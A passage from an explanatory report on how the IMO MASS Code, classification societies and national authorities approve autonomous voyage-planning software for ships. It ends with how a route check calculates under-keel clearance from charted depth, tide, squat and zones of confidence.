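The result then depends on how the "means to ensure" works. A check that reuses the planner's draught of 5.1 m will pass the leg even if its charts are accurate, while one that takes the draught from the ship's loading records will reject it. The Code separately requires a stability system that monitors loading, so the ship may well already have the data needed to expose the mistake.

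If the check misses the error, the master's chance of catching it depends on how the plan is presented. A line on a chart with a green tick gives the master no reason to object. A summary that shows "draught 5.1 m" and the smallest clearance on each leg lets a master who knows the ship is loaded spot the error in seconds. A flag state could reasonably decide that only the summary is "in a form that allows the master to approve the plan", because nobody can meaningfully approve a clearance without seeing the draught used to calculate it.

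If a shore office had generated this plan and sent it to the ship, the ANS could confirm that it had received the plan without errors, even though the plan was for the wrong draught. The master's duty to verify that the plan is correct would then be the remaining safeguard.

### When a change needs fresh approval

The Code requires the master to approve "any modification" to a supplied plan, but it defines neither "modification" nor "voyage plan". Suppose the master corrects the draught, the ANS finds a deeper route and the ship sails. During the voyage, the ship turns to avoid a fishing vessel, slows down because its berth is not ready, and later needs a new track around a hazard in a navigational warning. Without those definitions, it is unclear which of these changes during the voyage need the master's approval.

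An avoidance manoeuvre is probably not a modification. Collision and grounding avoidance has its own provisions, which require timely action based on an assessment of risk and do not mention prior approval. The provisions on route execution also use a separate term, "deviation", and require the ANS to alert the master when circumstances make one necessary. The distinction also has a practical reason, because on the invented coastal leg the ship would reach the 10 m contour three minutes after turning, which leaves very little time to wait for a master's decision.

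If the ship then returns to its planned track, the plan has not changed. But if the ANS drops a waypoint or draws a new leg to rejoin the route farther on, it has changed the plan, and the case for requiring approval is much stronger.

The new track around the hazard is a modification in the ordinary sense of the word, so under the rule for supplied plans, the ANS could not follow it until the master had approved it. An ANS that applied this rule would not have followed the track that led Muros onto the sandbank, because the master had never approved that track. If the ANS developed the original plan itself, a replan could count as a newly developed plan, which the ANS has to present for approval, but the Code does not expressly prohibit the ship from following it in the meantime.

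Changes of speed are harder to classify. IMO's guidelines treat safe speed as part of the plan, so even a small change could be a modification. Suppose a ship has to cross a bar 132 nautical miles ahead at high water. If it slows from 12 to 11 knots on the same route, it will arrive after 12 hours instead of 11, when the water may be too shallow.

If every change needs approval, a planner that recalculates hourly could send the master 24 requests a day, some of them at night. According to IMO's report on the May session, the Committee decided that the Code needed no separate provisions at this stage on delegating the master's tasks and duties. The Code therefore leaves open whether a watch officer or remote operator could approve a revised plan while the master sleeps.

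One workable solution would be for the master to approve a corridor and a range of speeds before departure. Changes within those limits would then count as carrying out the plan rather than modifying it. The Code's reference to "pre-defined limits of allowable deviation" gives this some support, though the Code does not expressly authorise approval in advance. The checker would have to test the whole corridor at every permitted arrival time. Otherwise, the master would be approving routes that no person or program had examined.

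### How a flag state approves the ship

The master approves an individual voyage plan, but the flag state must approve the ship that will carry out such plans, including the systems that produce them. Chapter 6 sets out five steps for this approval, starting with a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its autonomous and remote functions, and the limits on their use. The steps may overlap, and the table shows how they apply to a ship that develops its own plans.

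| Step | What happens | Example for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | The applicant submits the concept of operations, an outline design, a high-level risk assessment and a proposed basis for approval | The applicant states that the ANS will plan coastal voyages between named ports |
| Preliminary design approval | The Administration considers a fuller risk assessment, the division of tasks between people and software, departures from existing rules, and a test plan | The documents specify who approves plans and replans, and where that person works |
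| Testing, simulation and other verification and validation | The applicant carries out the agreed tests and reports the results | Tests include a wrong draught and a missing chart update |
| Final approval | The applicant shows that the ship meets the agreed basis for approval and proposes survey requirements | The approval limits planning to waters with sufficiently detailed charts |
| Operation | The ship works under any conditions the Administration has set, and some changes require a new assessment | The company wants to add a new trading area |

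The Code's approval process covers the ship as a whole, with testing of the individual systems within it. A software company therefore cannot obtain one Code certificate for its planner that covers every ship using it. This makes sense because the same planner may be safe on a ship with a reliable draught sensor and unsafe on one where somebody types in the draught by hand.

The applicant has to describe the division of tasks in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, in enough detail for the Administration to evaluate the human operators' workload. This description should include the expected number of replan approvals per watch, because the system will be much harder to change if the Administration sees that figure only after the ship enters service.

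### Certificates, surveys and software updates

Under chapter 5, an approved ship carries a MASS Safety Certificate with a detailed record attached. The record describes the concept of operations, the division of tasks, any departures from existing rules and the ROCs that may operate the ship. An inspector should therefore be able to check in the record whether the ship may plan its own voyages. A ROC needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

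A provisional certificate allows a ship to begin operating while it is still being tested, but only for a stated period and in a stated area. The ship's individual systems must already have passed their own tests. IMO reports that before the Code was adopted, it was somewhat unclear whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates. The adopted text assigns the task to the flag state's Administration. The resolution also lets governments require additional safety measures within their own jurisdictions, so a provisional certificate may not be enough to test in another country's waters.

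Annual, intermediate and renewal surveys follow the initial survey. Major modifications require an additional survey, and the Code's examples include software updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a system. Replacing the planner would probably require one. A change to the fuel weight is harder to classify. In the earlier grid example, raising it from 1 to 4 moved the route from well clear of the bank to straight across it, but someone could make that change in a settings file without affecting compatibility, security or stability in the usual software sense.

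Other provisions only partly cover this kind of change. The company should re-evaluate the concept of operations after a software change, but it has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment only if the change alters that concept. A change to the planner's fuel weight may not alter it. An applicant and a flag state can solve the problem by listing the planner's safety-critical settings in the approval documents and agreeing which changes require new tests. The list should also cover retraining the planner or replacing its language model.

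### What the software principles add

Chapter 10 contains eight principles for software in general: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the prevention of unintended bias. The chapter does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning, so the same principles apply to a planner trained with machine learning and to a conventional route calculator.

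Several principles have fairly clear consequences for a planner. Proportionality requires an explicit ODD, the range of conditions in which the system is designed to work. A planner approved for well-charted European ports should therefore not plan an Arctic voyage just because a customer enters an Arctic destination. Reliability requires testing and assurance throughout the software's life, which is the Code's best basis for retesting after settings change. Accountability requires that an auditor can examine the software and trace it to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it.

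Explainability is more difficult. Software should be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes, and the relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology. A grid planner can meet even a strict version of this test. In the earlier example, with a fuel weight of 1, it could report totals of 5.66 for the route well clear of the bank and 5.83 for the route along its edge, and show how distance and penalties produced each total.

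A policy trained by reward has no comparable list of reasons. Its developer can document the training data, the reward and the test results, but these explain how the system was built, not why it turned north at a particular point. A language model can produce a fluent reason for any waypoint, but that reason may have played no part in choosing it. The Code's text contains elements of two readings and provides no test for choosing between them. It may require a faithful explanation of each decision, which many learned planners will have difficulty providing, or only that staff understand the system's methods and limits, in which case good documentation and staff training may be enough.

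A narrower explanation may be more useful for voyage plans. The master needs to know which draught, chart edition, forecast and clearance the planner used, and which limit the plan comes closest to breaching on each leg. A checker can supply this even if the planner's reasoning remains obscure. IMO's record-keeping provisions support this approach. Logs should make it possible to reconstruct automated decisions, and the ship must keep them for at least 30 days.

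The principle on unintended bias is a single sentence with no further guidance. A planner could plausibly be biased if its traffic network were built mostly from the tracks of ships with a small draught, because it would then favour shallow routes for every ship.

Chapter 10 sets no numerical safety target. It refers to standards such as IEC 61508, which grades safety functions partly by their permitted failure rates, but the chapter does not assign a grade to voyage planning. An applicant therefore has to compare the planner's safety with that of other ships, not with a figure in the Code.

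### As safe as a conventional ship

The Code's benchmark is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". This benchmark appears in the preamble, the objectives, the evaluation criteria and the chapter on risk assessment. The definitions do not include "conventional ship", but according to the preamble, such a ship differs from a MASS because it lacks autonomous or remote technology that augments or replaces the onboard crew's work.

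*Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a joint submission by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, the association of classification societies, reproduces a slightly different preamble from an early 2026 draft, which called for safety "equivalent to that expected of a conventionally operated ship". "Conventionally operated" pointed more directly than the final wording to the way people run a ship. The final wording could refer to the accident record of existing ships, compliance with the existing rules, or the performance of a competent crew.

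Accident records look like the most objective comparison, but they are almost useless for a new type of ship. Suppose comparable conventional ships run aground once in every 1,000 ship-years, a figure invented for this example. If a fleet of autonomous ships has no groundings at all in n ship-years, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its grounding rate is about:

3 / n

Showing that the grounding rate is no higher than 1 per 1,000 ship-years would take about 3,000 ship-years without a grounding, or 60 years for a fleet of 50 ships. Even then, the record would not show how much was due to the planner and how much to the lookout systems, the remote operators and luck.

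Actual records may also set the wrong standard because they include ships whose officers ignored warnings or changed the route without the master's approval. A planner that made such mistakes as often as the industry average would match the records, but few people would say it provided the safety "expected" of a ship.

Compliance with existing rules is easier to test. An assessor can check whether a plan contains everything in IMO's guidelines and keeps the clearances that the company requires on its crewed ships. This would catch missing contingency plans and many unsafe legs, but it would not show whether the plan allows sensible room for traffic, because the rules leave what counts as "sufficient sea room" to professional judgement.

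Comparing the software directly with competent officers seems the most practical option for the planning function. Officers and software could plan the same voyages, and reviewers could assess the plans without knowing who produced them. Suppose 2% of the officers' plans contain an unsafe leg, again an invented figure. By the same formula, 150 independently chosen software plans with no unsafe leg would support a claim that the software's rate is no higher than about 2%. A company could feasibly run this test and repeat it after every major update. The test would still miss any hazard the reviewers overlooked, and it would not measure what an officer learns by preparing the plan.

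The benchmark also applies to the ship and its functions together, not to the planner alone. A weak planner with an excellent checker may be safer than a good planner with no checker. Under the Code, the applicant develops evaluation criteria from the Code's principles, its functional requirements and the risk assessment, then agrees them with the Administration. This makes the benchmark usable, but two flag states could accept quite different evidence for the same ship.

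### From voluntary code to binding rules

IMO plans to refine the Code through an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies report how it works in practice. Under the road map, IMO is to develop the mandatory code from 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 together with a new SOLAS chapter, and bring both into force on 1 January 2032.

Several delegations thought that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious, but kept 2030 as its target for adoption and accepted that it might have to revisit the date. Earlier delays support the delegations' doubts. Cain and Orford (2022), in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, reported a plan to adopt the voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and bring the mandatory one into force in January 2028. Adoption of the voluntary code slipped by well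 over a year, and the target for the mandatory code's entry into force has already moved back four years, to 2032.

As of early December 2026, the experience-building phase still lacked a framework because the working group had run out of time to discuss one in May. The Committee next meets from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Its planned tasks include the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. Shipping Australia's *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code* argues that the phase should stress-test the Code in real operations rather than be a passive reporting exercise.

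How much IMO learns about voyage planning will depend largely on the reporting template. If ships report only accidents, a small fleet will produce almost no evidence about planning software by 2030. If they also report how many plans masters rejected or corrected, how often the software replanned, and how long each approval took, a few dozen ships could provide useful data within a year or two. IMO could also use those figures to decide which changes to a plan need a master's approval.

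## What do classification societies and national authorities ask for?

Under the MASS Code, the applicant and the flag state decide what is adequate to ensure that a voyage plan is safe. Classification societies do much of the detailed work behind that decision. Their rules cover how a company should document, test and maintain an autonomous system. But Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work for the classification society DNV, acknowledge that the industry still needs more quantitative performance measures and standardised tests. A planner can therefore go through a long approval process even though no one has set a minimum standard for its routes.

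### What "approved" can mean

A classification society can approve a navigation system at several stages, and a press release may refer to any of them. The stages below come from the American Bureau of Shipping's (ABS) *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024).

| Stage | What ABS examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in principle | A new concept, possibly before the design is complete | A statement that the concept meets the intent of the rules, with conditions for the final design |
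| Product design assessment and type approval | A product that the supplier can make repeatedly to the same design | A certificate, which for a design assessment records the approved function, its scope and its risk category |
| Class notation | The function as permanently installed on one ship | A code that shows which autonomous function the ship has and how people supervise it |
| Survey | The installed function, at annual and special surveys | The ship keeps its notation if the surveyor is satisfied |

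An approval in principle provides the least assurance. Under NI641, its guidelines for autonomous shipping, the French society Bureau Veritas gave one to GAMA, an autonomy system that can be fitted to existing vessels. Sea and Job reports that the approval rests on "a design-level assessment" within a defined scope. According to the announcement, it will speed up flag-state approval and provide a clear path to full certification, but a planner at this stage may not yet have produced a route for a real ship.

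Under the MASS Code, a software company cannot get a single approval that covers many ships. Type approval comes closest, but its scope matters because a certificate that assumes a correct draught gives no assurance about a ship that supplies a wrong one.

For a notation, ABS reviews the concept of operations, the risk assessment, the test and survey programmes, and the procedure for managing changes. Testing starts with individual systems and ends with the whole function on board, though much of it can take place in simulation first. The supplier may test a model of the control system, then the actual code, and finally the code running on the hardware that will go to sea. Testing on that hardware can expose timing and connection faults that testing the model would miss. If the simulator and the planner use the same simplified depth grid, none of these tests will reveal a rock missing from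 the grid.

After installation, the owner has to keep records of software changes and submit any modification of an approved system to ABS. Changes that need managing include patches, revised models, new data sources and different staffing levels. The list is open-ended but, like the MASS Code, does not mention settings such as the planner's fuel weight, so an applicant should name these settings in the change procedure.

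DNV uses different names for a similar process. Its system qualification assesses a technology, while its concept qualification assesses the whole vessel and how the owner intends to operate it. According to DNV's *Autoremote vessels*, concept qualification is for ideas that challenge existing regulations and therefore need a maritime administration's explicit approval. DNV examines the concept of operations, the safety and maintenance philosophies, the test strategy and the test reports. It can also assess the safety of pilot tests during the process, because some developers don't know exactly what they will build until they have tried something and failed.

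### One ship, two labels

DNV published its first guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships, CG-0264, in 2018. It has since updated the guideline and added the AROS family of notations, which took effect on 1 January 2025. According to DNV's *AROS Class Notations*, the notations cover navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Each notation also records the mode of operation and whether people control the function from on board, off the ship or both.

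ABS classifies functions by who carries out each step in a loop of monitoring, analysis, decision and action. A function is "smart" if software does the monitoring and analysis and a person does the rest. It is semi-autonomous if people and software share the decision or the action, and autonomous if software does all four steps.

The two scales do not correspond, as four possible arrangements for the small cargo ship show. The entries are the most likely classifications, because a society would look at the details of each case.

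| Arrangement | DNV mode | ABS level |
|---|---|---|
| The planner suggests a route, and an officer decides whether to use it and navigates the ship | Decision support | Smart |
| The master approves the route, and an ANS follows it under supervision | Decision support for planning, supervised autonomy for execution | Semi-autonomous |
| An ANS plans and follows the route without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can override it | Supervised autonomy | Autonomous |
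| The same, but people intervene only in exceptional circumstances | Full autonomy | Autonomous |

In the third arrangement, two owners of identical ships could truthfully describe them differently, one as "autonomous" and the other as having "supervised autonomy". To compare the ships, a flag state would need to ask who decides on a route, who can stop the ship from following it, and how much time that person has to do so.

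A second limitation of the notations is that they don't show whether the software writes the voyage plan or only follows one. DNV's example AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) describes a ship with navigational decision support on parts of the voyage, supervised autonomy on others, and control both on board and ashore. An ABS example, AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2), describes a navigation function that operators on board and ashore supervise periodically. ABS adds a record comment that names the individual functions, such as collision avoidance, and how serious a failure in each would be. An inspector who wants to know whether anyone assessed the planner should check that comment and the concept of operations.

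Bureau Veritas's white paper, as summarised in IIMS's *Autonomous shipping whitepaper explores degrees of automation*, distinguishes the degree of automation, meaning how much decision-making people hand over to the system, from the degree of control. Lloyd's Register instead used a single scale in its 2016 procedure for autonomous ships, from AL 0 (manual operation) to AL 6 (full autonomy without supervision). It followed this in 2017 with a goal-based code for unmanned marine systems. The Japanese society ClassNK published guidelines for automated and autonomous operation in 2020. The Lloyd's Register and ClassNK documents are all older than the MASS Code, so an applicant has to check them against its provisions on voyage plans.

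### What the rules ask of a route

The ABS requirements have no chapter on voyage planning. An appendix of possible goals for a fully autonomous vessel lists weather monitoring and routing, notices to mariners and compliance with COLREG as subjects the designer should address. The goals don't specify a clearance, a safety margin or a method for checking a leg of the voyage.

DNV's guideline has a chapter on navigation functions, and its notations combine functional requirements with a risk assessment. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains that the requirements vary with the system and the notation, but generally include the ability to monitor and respond to abnormal events. It adds that requirements cannot fully cover the novel concepts DNV's engineers expect to see, so the risk assessment has to address what the requirements leave out.

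This gives the applicant a lot of influence over the standard that the planner must meet. ABS requires tests of every functional scenario in the concept of operations. If that document sets a clearance but leaves out squat, as in the earlier example, the planner could pass every test and still be unsafe. A risk assessment would probably catch the omission if an experienced navigator took part.

ABS defines validation as evaluating whether a system meets the expectations of "the customer and other stakeholders". The customer for a voyage planner may mainly expect lower fuel bills. The MASS Code's definition suits safety assurance better because it focuses on safety in real operation. An applicant who uses ABS's process to support approval under the Code should therefore set acceptance criteria for safety separately from those for fuel and arrival time.

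DNV's engineers say one advantage of automated planning is that software can take more factors into account than a person can. If a berth is not ready, for example, the software may choose a longer route with a following wind, which may well save fuel. But a delay in port can then put the ship in waters that nobody considered when they approved the original route, so the test programme should include this scenario.

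### How much evidence a learned planner needs

ABS addresses machine learning specifically, while the MASS Code does not mention it. The amount of evidence ABS asks for depends on a function's risk category, which it derives from the level of supervision and the consequences of a failure.

| Risk category | Tests of critical software | Evidence for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Simulation or physical tests | Data sources and quality, independent training and test data, and results measured against criteria set in advance |
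| Medium | Simulation and physical tests | The same, plus version records, performance monitoring in service and triggers for retraining |
| High | Simulation and physical tests | The same, plus a risk assessment of the model, broad simulations, trials that include damaged sensors, and stated limits on the model's use |

These conditions apply to data analytics, which ABS defines to include machine learning, data mining and statistics. They therefore cover a planner trained by reinforcement learning and probably one built from the tracks of earlier ships. A planner that searches a grid with A* probably has to meet only the general software requirements, although the earlier example showed that it can send a ship across a bank while working as designed.

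Applying ABS's requirement for independent test data would have exposed the weakness in how the *JaxNaviSim* study selected its policies. ABS also requires the training and test data to have similar statistical properties. This allows a fair test of what the planner has learned, but it cannot show how a planner trained on the Gulf of St. Lawrence would perform in the Singapore Strait.

For high-risk functions, ABS deals with that problem by requiring a "model operation envelope". It accepts that developers cannot explore every condition through simulation and trials, so they must state the conditions, input ranges and reasonable decisions for which the model is suitable. The ship must then monitor those limits and respond if the model goes outside them, for example by handing control to the operator.

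An envelope is good at catching strange inputs but often misses wrong inputs that look plausible. A range check will reject a draught of 51 m reported by a faulty sensor. But if the planner uses the ballast draught of 5.1 m for a loaded ship, the check will accept it because the ship often sails at that draught. The test programme needs a case in which each input is reasonable on its own but the combination is wrong.

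Other societies are writing guidance on machine learning. Bureau Veritas' *NI692 Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) covers the systems' life cycle and gives recommendations for assessing them and examples of risk assessment. DNV has a recommended practice on the assurance of AI systems.

### What the person is there to do

ABS requires that an operator be able to intervene and regain control from an autonomous function "at all times", and surveyors test this on board. Its requirements do not cover fully autonomous, unmanned vessels, which it considers case by case. In Riviera's *Autonomy must be fit for purpose as MASS Code is finalised*, ABS's vice president for technology, Michael Kei, said that attention is moving from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported operations.

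DNV's documents have moved somewhat toward less human watchkeeping. *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), an earlier edition of DNV's CG-0264, covered four concepts, all with a qualified person keeping watch on board or ashore. The AROS notations also include full autonomy, and Vogler and colleagues discuss bridges that are unmanned for part of the time.

Being able to take control is a different safeguard from approving a plan. On the invented coastal leg, an operator who takes over after the ship has turned south has only minutes to act. Approval before departure would have given the master hours to notice that the leg was too close to the bank. ABS also requires a direct view of the operation or live video, unless this would not improve safety. Video can help an operator see a fishing boat ahead, but it cannot show whether the plan used the right draught.

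The societies divide responsibility for training differently. ABS leaves the qualifications of remote operators to the flag state and requires the owner to record them in the concept of operations. DNV has its own competence standard for ROC staff, ST-0324, which Neurohr, Saager and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025). They also point out that existing approaches treat remote-control equipment as part of the ship, so each ship's risk assessment includes the safety of the ROC. They propose a shared database of technical and human hazards that assessors could reuse.

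Reusing one ship's assessment for the next would save work, but the findings on operator workload are hard to reuse. A remote operations centre that copes with four ships may not cope with a fifth whose planning system sends an approval request every hour. The assessor has to add up the requests from all five ships.

### How national authorities differ

The flag state, not a class notation, gives a ship permission to sail with fewer people on the bridge. Coastal states can set further conditions in their own waters. National authorities have approached this decision in noticeably different ways.

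Norway relies mainly on equivalence. In 2020, the Norwegian Maritime Authority issued guidance for unmanned and partly unmanned ships, based on IMO's guidelines for approving alternatives to existing rules, MSC.1/Circ.1455. The applicant describes the concept, identifies the risks and shows how the design controls them. DNV uses the same IMO guidelines as the baseline for CG-0264 and acts as a third-party verifier for flag states. The container ship Yara Birkeland entered service in Norway in 2022 with a crew on board while its owner prepared for autonomous operation. Case-by-case qualification suits a ship that no existing rule fits, but it depends heavily on the quality of each risk assessment. According to Vogler and colleagues, it has led to inconsistent interpretations of safety and considerable extra engineering work.

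The third edition of the United Kingdom's Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, has an annex of standing rules for remotely operated unmanned vessels under 24 m. Owners of small survey craft therefore have published requirements to meet, while a large cargo ship still needs individual approval. The British approach is more predictable, but it depends on limits to vessel size and use that keep the consequences of a bad route fairly small.

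The United States helped develop the MASS Code, which U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes as an international regulatory framework for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The Code is voluntary and does not change American laws on crews and watchkeeping. Congress separately authorised a pilot programme in 2022, but only for remotely controlled or autonomous vessels that support the recovery of rockets at sea. A domestic operator planning any other use cannot assume that complying with the Code is enough.

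Some flag states approve a system before it is tied to a particular ship. MarineLink reports that Liberia's ship registry gave approval in principle to HiNAS Control, from the South Korean companies Avikus and HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, after DNV issued a design verification report. The system uses AI to avoid collisions while maintaining optimal routes and speeds. The approval makes later applications easier, but a shipowner still has to show that the system works with the ship's sensors, crew and trade.

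### From trials to passengers in Japan

Japan has moved autonomous navigation from trials into ordinary passenger service. The Nippon Foundation, a private grant-making body, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 and ran trials on ferries and container ships in early 2022. In one trial, the container ship Suzaku sailed about 790 km from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back with a crew on board.

In December 2025, the ferry Olympia Dream Seto began using its autonomous navigation system on commercial voyages between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima. The ship had passed an inspection by Japan's transport ministry, and it still carries a crew. The ministry's decision applies to this ship and its equipment, not to the same software on other vessels. It rests on Japanese law because the MASS Code does not cover passenger ships.

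The ferry is a fairly easy case for voyage planning because it sails between the same ports every day. Navigators can examine the route in advance and refine it over hundreds of crossings. The system still has to deal with traffic, weather and berthing, which may be very difficult. But a good record on this route would provide little evidence of how well a planner would handle a voyage to an unfamiliar port. The programme's container ship Genbu, which was built with autonomous operation in mind, is closer to the cargo ships that the Code covers.

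### Marine equipment and the EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to ships that use European equipment. The Act lists the Marine Equipment Directive, 2014/90/EU, in section B of Annex I. Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by the section B laws from most of the Act, including the detailed duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

Those duties can still apply to ships indirectly. Article 105 of the Act amends the directive so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. A future equipment standard could therefore apply such requirements to an AI planner inside an approved ECDIS. Until then, the manufacturer follows the existing equipment standards.

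In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties. The delay would make little difference to marine equipment, because these duties do not bind it directly.

Planning software in a shore office may not count as marine equipment, because the directive covers equipment placed on board EU-flagged ships. It also does not fit easily into the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes managing road traffic but not shipping. The same optimiser could therefore fall under a marine equipment standard on the bridge and under few specific AI requirements ashore, even if it sends the same route to the same ship. The MASS Code is similarly uneven in its treatment of supplied and developed plans.

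### Can a society judge its own customers?

Shipowners, shipyards and equipment makers pay the societies that assess them. An owner who dislikes one society's demands can go to another, which gives each society a reason not to be much stricter than its competitors. Autonomous navigation may increase this pressure, because the societies also want to be part of a new market. DNV, for example, has signed cooperation agreements with Samsung Heavy Industries and the autonomy company Brinav. Such cooperation helps engineers learn how the technology works, but can make it awkward to reject a partner's product later.

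DNV says it has "no desire to push autonomy for the sake of autonomy". Classification societies also have a reputation to protect, and a serious accident on a ship they had approved could cost them far more than one customer's fees. This gives them an incentive to be careful, though the incentive is weaker for rare accidents that may not happen for years than for frequent ones.

Flag states provide a more formal check. They authorise societies to act for them, and IMO's code for recognised organisations requires those societies to be impartial. The final approval of an autonomous ship remains with the authorities. The strength of this check depends on whether the flag state has people who can challenge the society's assessment. In the HiNAS Control case, Liberia's approval followed DNV's evaluation. This division of labour is sensible, but the second approval adds little if a registry simply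 accepts the society's report.

Another reply is that the main societies share minimum requirements through IACS, so an owner gains less by switching societies. This argument is somewhat persuasive for computer systems in general, because the 2024 edition of the ABS requirements incorporates common IACS rules on software and hardware (E22) and on cyber resilience (E26 and E27).

There is much less agreement on autonomy itself. IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* (2026) calls the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to developing these ships. It adds that nobody can properly define or carry out verification and validation without specific requirements for the hardware and software. IACS is developing recommendations on risk assessment and communications, and a working group is looking at autonomous navigation. Unlike IACS's unified requirements, its recommendations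 do not bind its members. For now, two societies could still reach different conclusions about the same planner if it keeps too little distance from shoals.

Flag states could reduce this problem without waiting for a common standard. They could keep a set of test voyages that neither the supplier nor the society has seen, with complications such as an out-of-date draught reading, a newly reported wreck and a tide that the ship will miss if it slows down. The society could still run the tests and charge for them, but the customer could not tune the planner to pass, and the flag state could compare results from different societies.

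## How can a plan be checked against grounding?

Most of the shoals, rocks and wrecks that a ship could hit are already in the chart data, so a checker can look for them before the ship sails. It works out which water the ship might pass through and when, then compares the depth there with the depth the ship needs. It doesn't need to know how the planner chose the route. A flag state deciding what counts as an adequate "means to ensure" safety under the MASS Code would probably start with this kind of check.

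Under IMO's 2022 performance standards, an ECDIS should be able to run a complete route check and show the hazards it detects on the chart and, on request, as text. Some older equipment can do this too. But even a correct route check does little to prevent grounding unless a person or system acts on the result. The tanker Ovit in 2013 and the bulk carrier Muros in 2016 both ran aground on charted sandbanks that their route checks could detect.

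### From a line to a corridor

A ship never follows its planned line exactly, so the checker widens each leg by the cross-track limit on both sides. For the small cargo ship in the earlier examples, the limit of 185 m gives a corridor 370 m wide. A more careful check also adds half the ship's width and an allowance for ordinary position errors, but no practical corridor would be wide enough to cover the false positions that satellite interference can produce.

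Turns need a separate check. If a ship turns through 90 degrees with a radius of 0.5 nautical miles, it leaves the old leg 0.5 nautical miles before the waypoint and joins the new leg the same distance after it. Midway through the turn, the ship is about 270 m from both legs, which is beyond the 185 m limit. A checker that only widens the straight legs would not test the water there.

The checker then finds every charted object that the corridor touches. An ENC divides the sea into depth areas, each with a minimum and maximum depth, and contains separate objects for soundings, rocks, wrecks, land and restricted areas. If a depth area ranges from 10 to 20 m deep, the checker has to assume 10 m unless it has more detailed data.

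Rocks and wrecks need individual tests because they can rise far above the surrounding seabed. Under IHO's *S-52 updated for IMO S-100 ECDIS Performance Standard MSC.530(106)*, a working draft of display rules, an ECDIS flags an underwater rock or wreck if it is no deeper than the safety contour value. It flags a sounding only if the chart also marks that sounding as shallower than the surrounding depth area. A stricter checker can test every sounding in the corridor.

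For grounding alerts, IMO's standards require an ECDIS to use the largest-scale data in its database, whatever scale the officer has chosen for the display. A checker ashore or inside an ANS should do the same and record which chart cell it used for each leg. If no suitable cell covers a leg, the leg should fail, because an empty list of hazards would only mean that there was no suitable chart data to check the leg against.

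An ECDIS user can choose which categories of restricted area and isolated object to include in these warnings, and how close the route may come to them. Under the 2022 standards, the display must show a permanent indication when a category is off. If nobody will be looking at the display, the checker should report any plan checked with a category off as only partly checked.

Finally, the checker uses the timetable to calculate the earliest and latest arrival at each leg. It then takes the lowest predicted tide in that period and the highest speed the plan allows. Bridges and overhead cables need to be checked at the highest predicted tide, which leaves the least room above the mast.

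### How much water is left?

For each point in the corridor, the checker calculates:

clearance = charted depth + tide − draught − squat − wave response − survey uncertainty

Wave response is the extra depth the hull needs as it rolls, pitches and heaves. Survey uncertainty allows for errors in the charted depth. Squat depends strongly on speed. Svetak (2001), in *Ship Squat*, gives a simple formula for open water, usually credited to the naval architect C. B. Barrass:

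squat in metres = block coefficient × (speed in knots)² / 100

The block coefficient is the volume of the underwater hull divided by the volume of the smallest box that would enclose it. Typical values are 0.80 for a loaded oil tanker and 0.70 for a general cargo ship.

Take a tanker with a draught of 12.0 m and a block coefficient of 0.80. It crosses a charted depth of 15.0 m at 12 knots, with 1.0 m of tide. Its squat is 0.80 × 144 / 100, or about 1.15 m. With 0.5 m for wave response, the clearance before any allowance for survey uncertainty is:

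15.0 + 1.0 − 12.0 − 1.15 − 0.5 = 2.35 m

The formula applies to water between 1.10 and 1.40 times as deep as the draught. Here the ratio is 16.0 / 12.0, or 1.33. In deeper water the checker needs another formula. It cannot set squat to zero there, because according to Svetak, shallow water starts to affect a general cargo ship when the depth is about seven times its draught.

The result is slightly too high, which adds a margin of safety. ERDC (2004), a US Army engineering research centre, measured ships in Charleston Harbor and also found that Barrass's equation overestimated squat.

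The wrong inputs can easily use up that small margin. Svetak doubles the squat in a confined channel, which would take another 1.15 m from the tanker's clearance. His formula uses speed over the ground, but he notes that even a moored ship squats in a tidal stream, so the checker should use the speed of the water past the hull. If the tanker makes 12 knots over the ground against a 2-knot current, that speed is 14 knots and the squat is 1.57 m. A full-bodied ship like this tanker also sinks most at the bow if it floats level at rest, so the checker needs the draught at both ends.

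By the same formula, the fixed 0.5 m that the small cargo ship's officer allowed for squat may be too small. With a block coefficient of 0.70, that ship would squat by about 1.0 m if it crossed a patch 8 m deep at 12 knots. That allowance would be right at about 8.5 knots. The checker should therefore calculate squat itself.

### The same route on better and worse charts

Hydrographic offices grade the quality of their depth data by "zones of confidence". Kartverket's *Zones of Confidence (ZOC) Table*, from Norway's mapping authority, gives the uncertainty for each zone. Applied to the tanker, the values produce these results:

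| Zone | Search of the seabed | Depth uncertainty at 15 m | Clearance left | Position uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Full | 0.5 m + 1% = 0.65 m | 1.70 m | 5 m + 5% of depth |
| A2 | Full | 1.0 m + 2% = 1.30 m | 1.05 m | 20 m |
| B | Not full, uncharted hazards possible but not expected | 1.0 m + 2% = 1.30 m | 1.05 m | 50 m |
| C | Not full, depth anomalies may be expected | 2.0 m + 5% = 2.75 m | −0.40 m | 500 m |
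| D | Not full, large anomalies expected | Worse than C | No reliable figure | Worse than C |

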